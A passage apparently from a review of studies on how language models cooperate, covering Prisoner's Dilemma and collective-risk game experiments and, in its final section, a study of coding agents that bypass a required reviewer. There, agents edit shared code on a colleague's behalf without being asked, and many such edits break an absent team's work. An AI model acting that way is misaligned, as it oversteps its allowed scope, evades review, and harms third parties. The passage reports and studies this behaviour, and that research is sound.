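Cooperation doesn't always drop sharply when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier 100-round experiment. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma-7B fell from 93% to 88%, and Falcon-7B stayed above 87%. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-mini cooperated more when partners changed, and Phi-mini rose from 28% to 50%.

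This is better evidence that the models ignored the situation than that they cooperate robustly. They were prompted to maximise their own points, and in the shuffled version they had no record of a partner to reciprocate. A player with that goal should have cooperated less in that version, as people did. Qwen earned the full 300 points in both conditions only because its opponent also cooperated in every round, and it would have earned nothing against a defector.

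The experiment provides little evidence about current reasoning models. All five models are old, lack built-in reasoning and had to answer with one letter. The "shuffled" partner was a single agent without memory, and each model played one series per condition.

### Responding to partners, but not to the stakes

Huynh and colleagues used their collective-risk game to test whether more recent models adapt to their situation. Each player starts with 40 units and can give 0, 2 or 4 a round. If the group misses its target, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units, whereas if they all give nothing, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when *p* is above 1/2. Yet four of the five models gave about 20 units in total at every positive level of risk, which looks like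 excellent cooperation in self-play at high risk.

To test whether the models adapt, the researchers had each one play with five scripted partners. The target is out of reach if the partners give nothing, and they reach it without help if they always give 4. The model should give nothing in both cases, but it isn't told that its partners are scripted and may reasonably give something while it finds out. That doesn't justify giving after the outcome is certain. The table shows the units given per game, with those given after the outcome was certain in brackets.

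| Model | Partners give nothing | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The top three models stopped giving once it was pointless, while Qwen and Grok, which both ran without reasoning, kept giving. In games with partners who gave a fixed amount, most of the models reacted to the type of partner but hardly to the level of risk. The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving for every model except Grok. The level of risk explained at most 5%, though it would explain half for a player who always made the best response.

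Mixed groups revealed another weakness that did not appear in self-play. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target every time by giving exactly 2 units each round. When Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had given nothing extra to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude agents gave slightly more than necessary, so they could absorb the loss. Grok's much larger contributions also enabled most groups of Qwen agents to reach the target, but they encouraged free-riding, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

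Selection favoured different models in small and large populations. Within a group, players who give less earn more, whether or not the group succeeds. When the whole population is a single group of six, imitation therefore favours Qwen, which gave the least relative to the others. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because a model that makes its own group fail now falls behind players in other groups. A larger population helped cooperation here, but larger playing groups destroyed it in the simulation with 512 users.

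### Help that bypasses review

More willingness to help isn't always an improvement, even when no partner exploits it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent could edit its own files, and a reviewer had to handle changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents often edited their own files on a colleague's behalf, although nobody had told them to help and they shared no reward. All four models were recent and had reasoning enabled.

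At least one such favour occurred in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' main benchmark. Some tasks contained a trap, where the obvious change would break the work of a team that wasn't present. On these tasks, 43.7% of the favours did that damage, even though a safe alternative always existed. In those cases, cooperation harmed a team that wasn't part of it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never caused harm, while the other three models often did.

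In follow-up tests with GPT-6 Luna, agents told to edit only what their own task required stopped doing the favours, but their blocked colleagues' tasks then stayed unfinished. Automatic reports showing which earlier change had broken another team's work worked better, cutting the harmful share from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the agents helped each other slightly more often than before.
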